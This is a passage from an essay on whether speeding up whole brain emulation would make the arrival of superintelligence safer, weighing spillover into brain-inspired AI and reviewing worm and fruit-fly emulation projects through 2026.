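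In Bostrom's analysis, hastening emulation makes most sense for someone who doubts that humans can solve the control problem unaided and isn't very worried about competing powers, a second transition or spillover. The case is stronger if that person also expects emulation and designed AI at about the same time, because a small push could then change which comes first. Few people worried about AI would have met all these conditions, even in 2014. Salamon had been "most uncertain about" whether anyone could make emulation come first, and concluded only that the strategy was worth investigating.

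Some people, including Eth, continued to prefer emulation, but the 2026 memo calls the safety case for it "weak". When Salamon and Shulman were writing, the alternative to emulation was an AI that nobody could describe, and almost any human looked trustworthy by comparison. The memo instead compares emulations with language models, which researchers can inspect internally and have put great effort into training and testing. Researchers could inspect an emulation's software too, but they have never had one to practice on. The memo also questions whether even a perfect copy of a person would stay trustworthy in circumstances as strange as an emulation's.

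## The objection that emulation research speeds up brain-inspired AI

One member of the Singularity Institute's circle wrote in an online comment to the writer Gwern Branwen that "literally everyone" at the workshops after the Singularity Summits wished that uploads could come before AGI. The commenter would gladly have accepted faithful copies of people. But the neuroscience needed to make them seemed very likely to produce brain-inspired AI first, with neither a human upbringing nor human emotions, and nobody could see how to get uploads without also getting that kind of AI. Salamon reports only a "vast majority" at the 2009 workshop, so "everyone" may be an exaggeration or may describe a later meeting. Either way, many people in the group accepted premise 2 but could not see how to satisfy premise 3.

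The worry had come up earlier, when the institute was raising money for a study of emulation and AI. A researcher involved in the work warned that whether to speed up emulation was much less clear than whether it would be good to have. Shane Legg, a cofounder of DeepMind, had suggested that the scanning and neuroscience needed for emulation might make powerful AI possible well before anyone ran an emulation. In that case, faster scanning would mainly make AI arrive sooner and push it toward brain-inspired designs. The researcher also worried that the theory behind safe AI and the institutions to govern emulations might each need decades of work that money could not speed up, and nobody knew which needed the earlier start.

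### How partial knowledge becomes a different machine

A laboratory trying to copy a human brain would first build instruments and test them on animals and small pieces of tissue. It might learn how one type of neuron adjusts its connections, or how a patch of cortex predicts what the eyes will see next. The laboratory would need a huge number of accurate facts like these before it could run a copy of a person. An AI company may need only a few rough ones. If a learning rule from the cortex makes its programs learn faster, the company can put that rule into a machine of its own design and fill the gaps with ordinary engineering. It doesn't need the circuits behind pity or embarrassment, or anyone's memories. The resulting machine could learn as well as a person and have whatever goals its training happened to give it.

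In the 2014 discussion led by Katja Grace, Paul Christiano suggested that before an emulation was cheap enough to replace human workers, better knowledge of the brain might, for example, let researchers reproduce particular features of human thought, beat humans in some domains, or run the emulation itself on less computing power. He thought people would normally expect to build a rough version of an animal's ability before they understood it well enough to copy it exactly, though he was unsure whether intelligence follows this pattern. Another participant suggested copying a brain with a small neocortex, since a human brain would just be a larger version. The roadmap's animal milestones would then be hazardous, because someone could enlarge an emulated animal's cortex without waiting for a human scan.

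Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, argues in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* that brain-inspired AI needs only the brain's high-level algorithms and data structures. He thinks a full account of how a nervous system does everything it does is unlikely in the foreseeable future, even for the simplest worm. If he is right, researchers could know enough to build brain-inspired AI long before they know enough to emulate a person.

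The Oxford roadmap suggests a way around this. A project that can copy a brain without understanding it might produce few usable principles before it finishes. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Byrnes associates this hope with Robin Hanson and the researcher known as Davidad, and explains why he doubts it. In an online exchange, he argued that emulation can come before brain-inspired AGI only if nobody first understands the brain's algorithms. He guessed that emulation was about a century away, but would not rule out brain-inspired AGI within 20 or 30 years. He considered emulation very unlikely to come first, even with advocacy and targeted funding, so he had not thought very hard about whether that order would be good.

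The roadmap's claim that a brain can be copied without being understood matters for safety as well as for forecasting. To the extent that the claim is false, emulation researchers will have to learn how the brain works, and brain-inspired AI needs that same knowledge.

### The workshop after the 2011 Singularity Summit

The Singularity Institute tried to estimate probabilities for these questions at a two-day workshop after its 2011 summit. Anna Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the report, treated the workshop as an expert elicitation, which collects informed people's probabilities for things nobody can yet measure. The group estimated a roughly 14% chance of a good outcome if designed AI came first, whether or not its builders had aimed to make it friendly, and an 85% chance that brain-inspired AI would arrive before emulation.

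The participants reasoned that an emulation project would have to learn what the brain's components do as well as how to reproduce them in software. Learning what they do would already help anyone building brain-inspired AI. One could object that copying a system can be much easier than understanding it. Anyone can copy a Windows disc, but few people could work out how Windows operates from the finished program, and the brain is surely harder to reverse engineer. This comparison supports emulation only if copying a brain is more like copying a disc than like rewriting the program for an unfamiliar computer.

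A reader of the report also suggested that engineers with good software models of neurons might still be about as far from brain-inspired AI as engineers with transistors are from designed AI. Another reader answered that evolution had already made neurons suitable for building intelligence, and that engineers could study a working brain to see how to put them together. Researchers would also probably simulate the simpler parts of the brain first. This is a good reason to expect brain-inspired AI before emulation, but it doesn't show whether the probability should be 85% or 65%, which matters a lot to the decision.

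The group's best guess, by a very narrow margin, was that humanity should not accelerate technology related to emulation. The most important tiebreaker was that work on emulation would, if anything, bring machine superintelligence sooner, and the participants thought that less time to prepare would probably lower the chance of a good outcome. Salamon and Muehlhauser acknowledged many shortcomings in how they had designed the elicitation and called the verdict the group's current view.

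In the online discussion of the report, the cryptographer Wei Dai asked whether the timing argument also meant that humanity should not accelerate designed AI, and Muehlhauser agreed that it did. The argument is therefore a reason to slow every route to superintelligence, and no particular reason to prefer designed AI to emulation. Muehlhauser also agreed with Wei Dai's suggestion that some parts of emulation research might still be worth speeding up, just as the institute favored some kinds of theoretical work on AI. He added that the institute and FHI had spent thousands of hours discussing strategy and had published almost none of it, which left outsiders little to check the verdict against.

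### How safe emulation would have to be

The workshop's figures make it possible to estimate how safe emulation would have to be for a push to pay off. Suppose the push turns some futures in which designed AI would have come first into futures in which a brain-based technology does. In a fraction *p* of these, emulation wins the race, and in the rest, brain-inspired AI does. As before, S<sub>E</sub>, S<sub>D</sub> and S<sub>B</sub> are the chances of a good outcome if emulation, designed AI or brain-inspired AI comes first. The push helps only if

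*p* × S<sub>E</sub> + (1 − *p*) × S<sub>B</sub> > S<sub>D</sub>

The workshop's 85% leaves 15% for *p*, and its figure for S<sub>D</sub> is 14%. Take 5% for S<sub>B</sub> as an illustration, since most people in this debate thought brain-inspired AI the most dangerous of the three:

0.15 × S<sub>E</sub> + 0.85 × 0.05 > 0.14

S<sub>E</sub> > (0.14 − 0.0425) ÷ 0.15 = 0.65

Pushing for emulation would make sense only if emulation had better than a 65% chance of going well, counting the later transition to designed AI. Someone who gave emulation a 42% chance, three times the chance they gave designed AI, should still oppose the push.

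The next table keeps designed AI at 14% and varies the other two inputs. Each entry is the figure that emulation's chance of a good outcome would have to exceed.

| Chance that emulation beats brain-inspired AI | Brain-inspired AI goes well 0% of the time | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | impossible | 95% | 50% |
| 15% | 93% | 65% | 37% |
| 30% | 47% | 35% | 23% |
| 50% | 28% | 23% | 18% |

If the 85% should have been 70%, the requirement falls from 65% to 35%, and an optimist about emulation might well think it can meet that. The estimate for designed AI matters just as much. If designed AI has a 7% chance of going well instead of 14%, the requirement falls to 18%. If designed AI has a 20% chance of going well, even a perfectly safe emulation would not justify the push. The case for emulation is strongest for people who are very pessimistic about designed AI.

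The calculation uses the workshop's 15% as if it measured how *additional* research would divide its effects between the two technologies, which is what the decision depends on. The participants estimated something slightly different, namely which technology would arrive first. The effects of additional research would also vary by project. Money for general theories of learning might help brain-inspired AI almost exclusively, while money for handling large volumes of tissue might mostly help emulation. The calculation also leaves out the tiebreaker, which is that if the push brings superintelligence sooner and this lowers the chance of success on every route, emulation has to be even safer to justify the push.

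### Wei Dai and Vladimir Nesov

Wei Dai thought that he and another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, were both much more pessimistic than the workshop's 14%. By the arithmetic above, that should have made them both more willing to favor emulation, but they still disagreed.

Wei Dai pointed out that research on safe designed AI could also help people build dangerous AI. He had mostly stopped working on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, because his results seemed to help people building dangerous AI as much as people building safe AI. The only safe topics he could see were in ethics and the philosophy of philosophy, where extra money would achieve little. He knew less about emulation but guessed that it offered more research topics that would contribute little to brain-inspired AI. He was willing to postpone the theoretical work until emulation arrived, unless designed AI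 proved so much easier that there was no choice.

Nesov doubted that waiting would help. Emulation would give researchers far more time to work out how to make AI safe, but it would give the same extra time to rivals trying to make AI powerful. The safety researchers would gain an advantage only if they controlled most of the emulations, which he thought no more likely than solving the problem beforehand. He also questioned how much harm bringing a catastrophe forward would do. If it was coming anyway, an earlier date would not change its overall probability, and even a small chance of solving the problem first might be worth taking.

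Wei Dai replied that the race among emulations would at least be fairer. Safe AI is much harder to build than unsafe AI, so before emulation, the builders of safe AI need a large advantage in people and computers. Once emulation exists, a small lead in it might be enough. Whoever held that lead would already be powerful and would have no strong reason to rush into AI. Nesov answered that they might rush anyway out of "natural stupidity", and that researchers should therefore develop enough theory in advance to make a deliberate delay respectable.

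Nesov's objection applies even without spillover. A program could produce emulation first without helping brain-inspired AI and still achieve little if the people who controlled the emulations didn't care about safety. Wei Dai's point about decision theory implies that spillover counts against emulation research only to the extent that it is worse than the spillover from whatever else the same people would have done with their time and money.

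### Bostrom on coupling

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discussed spillover, which he called technology coupling. As Eth reads him, Bostrom held that someone who thinks emulation is safer than designed AI might still do better to promote designed AI, to keep brain-inspired AI from coming first.

Bostrom's conditions for promoting emulation, as summarized in *Superintelligence 27*, mostly match terms in the inequality. Pessimism about humans solving the control problem means a lower S<sub>D</sub>. Less concern about brain-inspired AI means a higher S<sub>B</sub> or *p*, and less concern about a second transition or competing powers means a higher S<sub>E</sub>.

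Promoting emulation research also makes more sense for people who want superintelligence to arrive neither very early nor very late. Those who want it as late as possible have reason not to speed up any route to it, while those who want it as early as possible would back whichever route is fastest. People who care mainly about those already alive may accept more risk to get it sooner, because most people alive today will die within a century unless advanced technology saves them.

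Some of these conditions are hard to combine. Most people who were extremely pessimistic about designed AI considered brain-inspired AI worse, so it would be hard for them to be calm about it.

### Eth's proposal for neural probes

Eth accepted that emulation research could speed up brain-inspired AI but thought the danger depended on the kind of research. In 2017, he proposed speeding up the development of nanoscale neural probes, devices small enough to record chemical and electrical activity inside a living brain. Both technologies need hardware and neuroscience, but in his view emulation also needs these probes, which brain-inspired AI could probably do without.

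His reason is that much of the brain's computation takes place inside individual cells and synapses. Neurons communicate through roughly ten common neurotransmitters and about two hundred less common chemicals, and can also affect their neighbors through local electric fields. An electron microscope shows only the structure of dead tissue, MRI is too coarse, and electrodes can record from only a few single cells at a time. Sandberg and Bostrom had hoped to combine large-scale scanning with laboratory experiments on neurons, but Eth doubted that this would capture enough detail. The designers of a brain-inspired machine can leave such details out. Where they don't know how the brain does something, they can write their own algorithm to do the same job.

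Eth therefore thought it would be dangerous for neuroscience to get far ahead of the probes. He preferred speeding up work on the probes to slowing down neuroscience. Far fewer people work on probes than on neuroscience, so one extra person can make a bigger difference there, and calls for a slowdown might provoke a backlash or leave neuroscience to less careful researchers. He was less sure about faster computers. They might favor emulation over brain-inspired AI, since emulation probably needs more computing power, but they would also make it easier to use brute force to produce an AI that nobody understood.

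After Eth published the paper, a reader suggested a route to emulation that might not need such detailed scanning. Surgeons could attach an artificial extension to a person's cortex, and it would gradually take over as the brain aged. Eth replied that its designers would still have to understand in great detail how the brain processes information. Without that understanding, the result might be intelligent but behave so unlike the original person that it would be closer to brain-inspired AI than to emulation. His reply supports Byrnes's view of the tradeoff, since less scanning would require more understanding of the brain.

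Eth conceded that better probes would also improve brain-inspired AI's chances of arriving before designed AI. He argued that the probes might still make brain-inspired AI less likely to come first. Emulation and brain-inspired AI share so much science that they would probably arrive close together, whereas designed AI might arrive much earlier or later. A small advantage is therefore more likely to change whether emulation arrives before brain-inspired AI than whether brain-inspired AI arrives before designed AI.

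As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that without the probes, designed AI comes first in 70% of possible futures, brain-inspired AI in 25% and emulation in 5%. The probes let emulation overtake brain-inspired AI in 20% of the futures brain-inspired AI would have won, so brain-inspired AI loses 5 percentage points. They also let brain-inspired AI overtake designed AI in 4% of the futures designed AI would have won, so it gains 2.8 points. Its chance of coming first therefore falls from 25% to 22.8%.

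The result holds only if designed AI is not too far ahead. If designed AI would come first in 90% of futures and brain-inspired AI in 8%, brain-inspired AI loses 1.6 points and gains 3.6 at the same rates. Its chance of coming first rises to 10%, so the probes fail Eth's own test, which forbids any increase. They might still be worth having. If designed AI has the workshop's 14% chance of going well and brain-inspired AI the illustrative 5%, the probes would improve the overall odds if emulation had better than about a 25% chance. This threshold is so much lower than 65% because emulation's gain is larger relative to designed AI's loss.

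No one has measured either rate of overtaking, and Eth gives no figures. In practice, a company looking for the brain's learning algorithm would probably want the probes as much as any emulation project would, and it could use the first recordings at once.

### The case that partial success does harm

The Effective Altruism Forum post that opposes emulation research develops this last worry at length. The post uses the term *partial brain emulation* for anything that reproduces some of what makes human brains powerful, even if it can't talk or think. An accurate long-term model of a single neuron would count, and for most of the argument, so would the tools for building one.

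The author expects these partial results to be unavoidable because some parts of the brain are much harder to study than others. They lie at different depths, and their processes take anywhere from milliseconds to days. In principle, a project could spend 95% of its time building a scanner, learning nothing about the brain, and then get all the data at once. The author considers this very unlikely and expects years of noisy, incomplete results. AI companies could use each of these results, and they are better at finding such uses than the people who produce the results. According to the author, the same thing happened with AI safety research, where work that engaged with real AI systems sped up AI without solving the safety problem.

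The post also answers several proposals for avoiding the danger.

One approach is to use machine learning to fill in whatever researchers cannot measure. A project could adjust the unknown parts of its model until the whole performs well, but it is easier to find parts that work than to find the parts a human actually has. In one imagined case, a copy behaves like a person for 30 seconds and then slowly diverges because it does not learn by human rules. Each gap filled this way makes the system more capable but not much more faithful to the human original, which weakens the reason for trusting it. The project would also have shown AI companies how to turn pieces of a brain into a working machine.

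A project might also try to avoid speeding up brain-inspired AI by leaving out learning and modeling only the fast electrical signals, which would not reveal how the brain forms new ideas. One objection is that the resulting emulation would be about as useful as a current language model, since it could not form long-term memories or develop new concepts. Without those abilities, it could hardly do the sustained AI safety research that made emulation attractive.

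The author doubts that a project could avoid speeding up brain-inspired AI by working in secret, because one large enough to succeed would have to prevent leaks for many years. Copying the brain without trying to understand it would be too inefficient in practice, so researchers would fall back on partial models and shortcuts. And a team that can copy a whole brain can also copy a small piece of cortex, which others could then duplicate and train.

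These replies are persuasive about projects that depend on understanding how the brain learns, but weaker against projects that only collect data. The author partly obscures this difference by defining emulation research as only research that helps reproduce the algorithms behind human intelligence, which makes harmful spillover almost true by definition. Mapping connectomes may fall outside that definition. The author believes "a little bit" in Byrnes's view that such mapping could reduce the risk, but suspects that any work powerful enough to lead to a useful emulation would produce dangerous results along the way.

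There is also little direct evidence of spillover so far. The author has the impression that AI has taken few ideas from neuroscience, and attributes this to neuroscience not yet having progressed far enough to offer much. That may be right, but AI would also have taken few ideas if AI companies had little need for them, and the success of deep learning had already made that possibility hard to dismiss when the post appeared. The author says that the history isn't crucial to the argument, and that the opinions in the post are mostly recent and not those of an expert in neuroscience.

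The post describes Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding that employs a neuroscientist who wants to collect brain data at several scales to help discover the brain's "core algorithm". It cites this as evidence that someone would quickly exploit any progress toward emulation. But Flourish could also change the recommendation. If it or another group had already found the dangerous algorithms but had not yet built a powerful AI with them, an emulation project would reveal little new, and racing to finish a human emulation might be worthwhile.

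## What worm and fly models showed about the pace of emulation

Spillover is a danger only if research toward emulation makes progress. During the 2010s, many people who followed that research because it mattered for AI came to think it was making very little progress. Most of their evidence came from attempts to model a worm.

The worm was *C. elegans*, the 302-neuron animal that the Oxford roadmap had suggested as a possible starting point. John White and colleagues published its wiring map in 1986 after fifteen years of work, much of it spent tracing neurons by hand on printed microscope images. Zanichelli and colleagues put the count at about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between neurons. Because the scan existed and computers could already handle a network of that size, the worm was a good test of turning a scan into a working model,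 the step that Sandberg found hardest to time.

### Taking stock of the worm

In an October 2011 LessWrong post, *Whole Brain Emulation: Looking At Progress On C. elgans*, the blogger Jeff Kaufman asked why nobody had uploaded a worm after 25 years. He found three projects that had tried to build a complete model, and none had got far. The most successful, at Hiroshima University, produced a simulated worm that backed away from a poke on the head. But the team didn't know how strong the worm's neural connections were, so they used a machine learning algorithm to search for strengths that gave the right reaction.

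Kaufman had expected to find successes. Having found none, he raised his estimate of the difficulty and guessed that human emulation was "probably hundreds of years" away. A few days later, in *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes* (2011), he showed his arithmetic. He assumed that a worm model would take ten more years on top of the fifteen that people had already spent, that a human would need a hundred times as much discovery, and that early successes would attract enough researchers to speed up the work tenfold:

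(15 + 10) × 100 ÷ 10 = 250 years

He thought nobody would upload a person this century, though he stressed that the figures were very uncertain. The factor of 100 was a guess, and two LessWrong readers disputed it. One pointed out that the Human Genome Project had also looked hopelessly slow while its scientists were still developing their methods. Another thought the hard part was understanding what happens inside individual cells, in which case the first worm emulation would come only shortly before the first human one. Kaufman replied that methods developed for worms might not transfer, since worms are transparent, thin enough for chemicals to reach every cell, and poor learners.

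Specialists disagreed about whether the worm was a fair test. Ken Hayworth, a neuroscientist who works on brain scanning, told Kaufman that nobody knew whether many of the worm's synapses excite or inhibit the next neuron. He expected a well-studied piece of mammalian brain, such as the retina, to be easier to emulate. Stephen Larson, who coordinated the OpenWorm project, answered that biologists knew no part of a mammal's brain in nearly as much detail. If Hayworth was right, the failure to emulate the worm was weaker evidence about emulating humans than Kaufman supposed.

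### OpenWorm and Dalrymple's project

Larson and David Dalrymple, then at MIT, replied to Kaufman's post by describing work they had just begun. Larson's project, OpenWorm, was an open-source effort to simulate the whole animal, from the ion channels in its cells to the movement of its body. Biologists had measured only a few of the worm's ion channels directly, so the project's volunteers had to infer others from different species. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the simulated neurons can make the body crawl in a basic way, but the body sends no sensory information back. In 2015, Larson told CNN that the project was "only 20 to 30 percent of the way" to where it needed to be.

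Dalrymple thought existing data could never be enough, because most of it came from dead worms. He planned to use optogenetics, in which biologists alter an animal's neurons so that light can switch them on. An automated microscope would activate neurons in a living worm thousands of times and record how the others responded. A statistical program would select the most informative neuron to activate next.

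He expected to finish in two or three years. When a reader asked for numbers, he gave a 76% chance that a complete functional simulation of the worm's nervous system would exist by June 2014 and a 99.8% chance by January 2020. He assigned 0.16% of the remaining 0.2% to the problem being too hard to solve by then, and the rest to a disaster disrupting neuroscience. He admitted that this was probably the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long one's own projects will take. He left the project in 2012 and later wrote that with $1 million in seed funding he would not have had to cancel it when he did.

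In 2014, news stories announced that scientists had uploaded a worm's mind into a small robot. Kaufman replied in *We Haven't Uploaded Worms* (2014). As far as he could tell, the robot's builder had set the strength of every connection to +1 or −1. Nobody had measured the strengths in an actual worm, and the robot could not learn. As a better test, he proposed training one group of worms to respond to a stimulus in one way and a second group to respond in another, then scanning both groups and running the copies. If each copy responded as its original had learned to, that would be good progress toward uploading a particular animal.

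Seven years later, a LessWrong user called niconiconi reviewed progress again in *Whole Brain Emulation: No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years* (2021). Niconiconi found no working simulation from either project and endorsed Kaufman's pessimism. LessWrong's editors featured the post, and AI safety writers later cited it, including Steven Byrnes, although he said he was unfamiliar with the details.

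Readers corrected the post in the comments. They pointed to a little progress. Interns at Johns Hopkins had built a crude model worm that turned around when it hit a wall, and a laboratory had begun measuring how activity in one neuron affects others. The post had also treated simulating a typical worm and uploading a particular one as one problem. Several people, including Dalrymple, attributed the slow progress more to a lack of money and career incentives than to any discovery that the task was impossible. One reader compared the task to landing a rocket upright. An airliner first landed automatically in 1964, but if an underfunded laboratory had failed to do the same with a rocket by 1980, that would not have shown that the feat was centuries away.

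The comparison is fair to Dalrymple, whose method nobody had properly tried. It weakens Kaufman's calculation, which treats calendar years as a measure of effort. But funding without the right data has not worked either. In 2013, Henry Markram secured about €1 billion from the European Union to simulate the human brain, and the project failed to meet its goals. The worm's history is good evidence that informed enthusiasts were badly overconfident about dates, but it is much less useful for predicting any particular date in the future.

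One reader was surprised that niconiconi wanted faster progress, expected most LessWrong users to disagree, and thought the lack of progress might be "a quite good thing". Another replied that uploading was still worth pursuing as a way to avoid death.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Dalrymple compared a connectome to a circuit diagram with all the component symbols erased and only the wires left. For example, suppose neurons A and B each connect to neuron C, which fires when its total input exceeds 1. If A's connection has a strength of +2 and B's has −2, activity in A makes C fire and activity in B prevents it. Swapping the two strengths reverses this behavior without changing the wiring.

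Neurons also communicate without synapses. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, small signaling molecules that can drift between cells not connected by a synapse. Biologists have identified 461 pairings between these molecules and their receptors. In one experiment, researchers activated neurons with light and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often traveled differently than expected from the wiring, partly because of neuropeptides.

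A worm can also learn that a certain temperature means food and afterwards seek it out. It grows no new neurons or connections to do this, so the strengths of its existing connections must change. To learn as the worm does, a model needs the rules by which those strengths change, and nobody can read those rules from a scan.

Larger brains also have slower processes. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Byrnes describes neurons that help an animal learn to avoid a food that made it ill. A new taste starts chemical changes in these cells that last three to eight hours, so nausea later in the day can still affect them. An experimenter who assumed that a neuron's behavior depended only on the previous few seconds would collect data that made no sense. Byrnes also describes a group of neurons that release the hormone oxytocin in synchronized pulses during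 breastfeeding. Researchers knew exactly what pattern they were trying to explain but still needed decades to reproduce it from the properties of the cells.

None of this refutes the claim that a brain can be copied without being understood, because the roadmap never relied on wiring alone. Dalrymple's plan to stimulate neurons and fit a model to the responses needed no theory of what the worm was doing. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains*, a 2025 essay by a researcher who builds worm simulations, proposes a similar approach with newer tools. Microscopes can now film activity throughout a worm's brain, and machine learning could search thousands of such recordings for the equations that govern each neuron.

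This way of avoiding theory works only when researchers can observe the whole brain while it is active. With current techniques, light penetrates about three quarters of a millimetre into tissue, which limits the method to worms, flies and young fish. To emulate a human brain, researchers would first have to learn from small animals how structure determines function, which would mean understanding a great deal about brains, though less than a theory of thought.

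Byrnes also argues that when a copied circuit malfunctions, its builders need to know what it should have been doing before they can tell which missing detail matters. They might build the model without understanding the circuit, but they would need that understanding to correct it. Since the first attempt will probably be wrong, copying a brain avoids less of this work than the roadmap suggested.

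### Where the field stood in 2025

The survey by Zanichelli and colleagues is more optimistic than the LessWrong posts because it covers instruments and data as well as finished models. The cost of reconstructing one neuron fell from an estimated $16,500 in the original worm project to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Most of the savings came from better microscopes and AI software that traces neurons through the images. Since 2008, the amount of information researchers can record from a living brain at one moment has grown about a hundredfold.

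Even at $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain, with its roughly 100 billion neurons, would cost $10 trillion. Reducing that to $10 billion would require the price per neuron to fall another thousandfold. The price halved about every five years between 1986 and 2025, and at that rate a thousandfold drop would take until the late 2070s. This estimate is rough, since human neurons are larger and harder to trace than a young fish's, while tracing software has lately improved much faster than the long-run average.

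| | Wiring mapped at the level of synapses | Activity recorded in the living brain |
|---|---|---|
| Worm | Complete, about ten datasets | About half of its neurons at once |
| Larval zebrafish | Whole brain imaged, tracing under way | About 80% of the brain |
| Adult fruit fly | Complete | Tens of thousands of neurons |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | About a million neurons, roughly 1% |
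| Human | About one cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully checked | Tiny patches, in patients |

Even the best recordings are incomplete. Most detect calcium, which rises when a neuron is active but changes too slowly to show each spike, the brief electrical pulse that many neurons use as a signal. Nobody has recorded every spike from even 90% of the neurons in any organism's brain. In one of the largest worm datasets, researchers recorded about 150 neurons in the head at fewer than two images a second, in 16-minute sessions. Neural networks trained on recordings from 284 worms can predict neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead.

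Nobody can yet infer function from structure well enough to make up for missing recordings. Zanichelli and colleagues expect the gap between maps and recordings to widen in larger animals, because researchers can store a dead brain for years before imaging it but must keep a brain alive while recording from it.

Some people's estimates have nevertheless become shorter. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes how its writer once found brain emulation absurd, after reading an older projection that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and $7–21 billion for proofreading alone. After a year of research, the writer thought recent breakthroughs offered a path to it.

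### Eon's fly

On 8 March 2026, Michael Andregg, chief executive of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, posted that the company had "uploaded a fruit fly". A video that reached millions of people shows the simulated insect walking across a sandpit toward food, stopping to clean dust from its antennae, then walking on and eating.

The brain model in the demonstration came from *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024). It has 127,400 neurons and was built from a fly connectome. Each is a *leaky integrate-and-fire* neuron, a simple model that fires when its accumulated input, which gradually drains away, reaches a threshold. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection, and software predicts from microscope images whether the connection excites or inhibits. The only adjustable number is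 the effect of a single synapse. The model has no neuromodulation, and its neurons are silent until something stimulates them.

Shiu and colleagues tested whether the model could predict which types of neuron make a fly extend its proboscis, the tube it eats with. They activated 106 types in the model, then did the same in living flies using light. The model predicted that 11 types would trigger the movement, and 10 of them did. It missed four others. Its predictions were therefore correct for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, although answering "no" every time would have scored 87%. Stimulating the model's sugar-sensing neurons gave stronger evidence. The correct motor neuron fired in every run, but after the team shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one run out of 100. For this reflex, at least, the measured wiring contains much of the necessary information.

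Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the company connected this model, which it puts at about 140,000 neurons, to a simulated body called NeuroMechFly. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons, the brain model runs, and the software reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands to the body. One sets forward speed, two others steer, and others trigger grooming or feeding. Separate controllers then move the legs. Their designers had trained them to imitate real flies, so they could already make the body walk without a brain model.

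Eon's staff set by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body. They added a second published model for vision, but describe its activity as somewhat "decorative" because it barely influences what the fly does. Hunger, hormones and learning are largely missing. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) acknowledges that the fly cannot form long-term memories and that its body came from a different source than its brain. He also claims "91% behavior accuracy" without explaining the figure. It matches the 10 of 11 correct predictions in the proboscis test, but Eon's technical account reports no measurement of the simulated fly's overall behavioral accuracy.

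### What the critics said

The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that the body produces most of the behavior viewers admire in Eon's video. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn a command such as "walk" into coordinated steps, and Eon simulated none of them. A short script that groomed when there was dust, fed when there was sugar and otherwise walked would have produced much the same video. The essay praises Eon's technical post for its candor and calls the integration useful engineering, but few of the millions of people who saw the claim read the post.

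The Carboncopies Foundation, which advocates emulation, agreed. Its *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* calls the result a "puppet effect", in which a body that can already walk turns even noisy signals into plausible steps. The foundation wants tests of what happens inside the model, such as whether its neurons fire in the same patterns as a real fly's and whether it has an individual animal's memories.

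The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports that biologist Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected a model of the worm's connectome to a simulated fly body and trained the combination to walk, which it did well. Srinivas Turaga, who models fly brains at the Janelia Research Campus, said that any random network connected in Eon's way might do the same. The comparison isn't exact, because Brunton's team trained the link between brain and body, while Eon says it set that link by hand. But the experiment does show that lifelike walking isn't evidence of a lifelike brain. Philip Shiu, a coauthor of the 2025 survey and by then Eon's head of engineering, conceded that Eon's fly was "not a full blown copy" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model.

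Zanichelli and colleagues had already proposed that even a minimal emulation needs, among other things, neurons divided into compartments, interacting chemical signals, and connections that can grow, weaken and disappear, all of which Eon's fly lacks.

### A fly with controls

In October 2026, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues ran the comparison that Turaga had asked about (*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*). They used a connectome of one fly's brain and nerve cord, with 172,433 neurons, and kept the settings of Shiu's model without training anything. Twenty simulated flies, with different random inputs and starting conditions, searched nine arenas containing 32 odor sources behind walls.

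| Condition | Odor sources reached |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 95% |
| Same number and type of connections for each neuron, partners shuffled | 18% |
| Measured wiring with the mushroom body, a center for smell and learning, disabled | 11% |
| Random walk at the fly's own speed | 7% |
| Leg commands replayed with the senses off | 2% |

The shuffled network had the same body and the same rules linking body to brain, so the body cannot explain the difference, and the measured wiring clearly mattered in this case.

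Before using the simulated body, Minnick and colleagues tested 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew, and only seven met the criteria they had written down in advance. In the model, a neuron that triggers an escape jump could not activate the jumping muscle's motor neuron, because the link between them is largely electrical in a real fly and is missing from the connectome. The pathway worked once they added the link by hand. A steering neuron increased leg activity on the expected side, but the rule that converts leg activity into walking would turn the simulated fly the wrong way.

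The model also responded far too strongly to smells. An odor activated 68% of the mushroom body's main neurons, compared with 5–10% in a living fly, and two different odors activated nearly the same ones. To fix this, Minnick and colleagues reduced the output of one class of neurons to 15% of its original value. They then added a rule from earlier experiments, in which dopamine weakens certain synapses, and the simulated fly learned to avoid an odor it had previously approached. Both changes depended on decades of research into how flies smell and learn. Nobody understands most circuits in the human brain that well, which is the difficulty Byrnes described.

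### Stalled or slow?

Some projects stalled, including OpenWorm and Dalrymple's. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) was still proposing *C. elegans* for "a first actual attempt" at a model built up from the worm's molecules and wiring. Nobody has reported passing Kaufman's test, or the similar one in the 2008 roadmap, with the worm or any other animal.

The field kept moving, though. In 2011 the only complete connectome belonged to a worm, and by 2026 an untrained model with more than 500 times as many neurons could find its way to food. Anyone who read only the posts about worms would probably have lengthened their estimate too much. But most of the gains came in mapping and computing, where the roadmap had predicted steady progress. Learning rules and brain chemistry, which had the weakest forecasts in 2008, are still largely absent from the models.

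Emulation therefore advanced, but more slowly than AI, and it came to rely on AI. Software that traces neurons automatically is a main reason connectomes became affordable, and Zanichelli and colleagues consider further improvements essential for mapping mammalian brains. This makes it harder for emulation to arrive first, since part of its progress depends on better AI.

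## How deep learning overtook emulation

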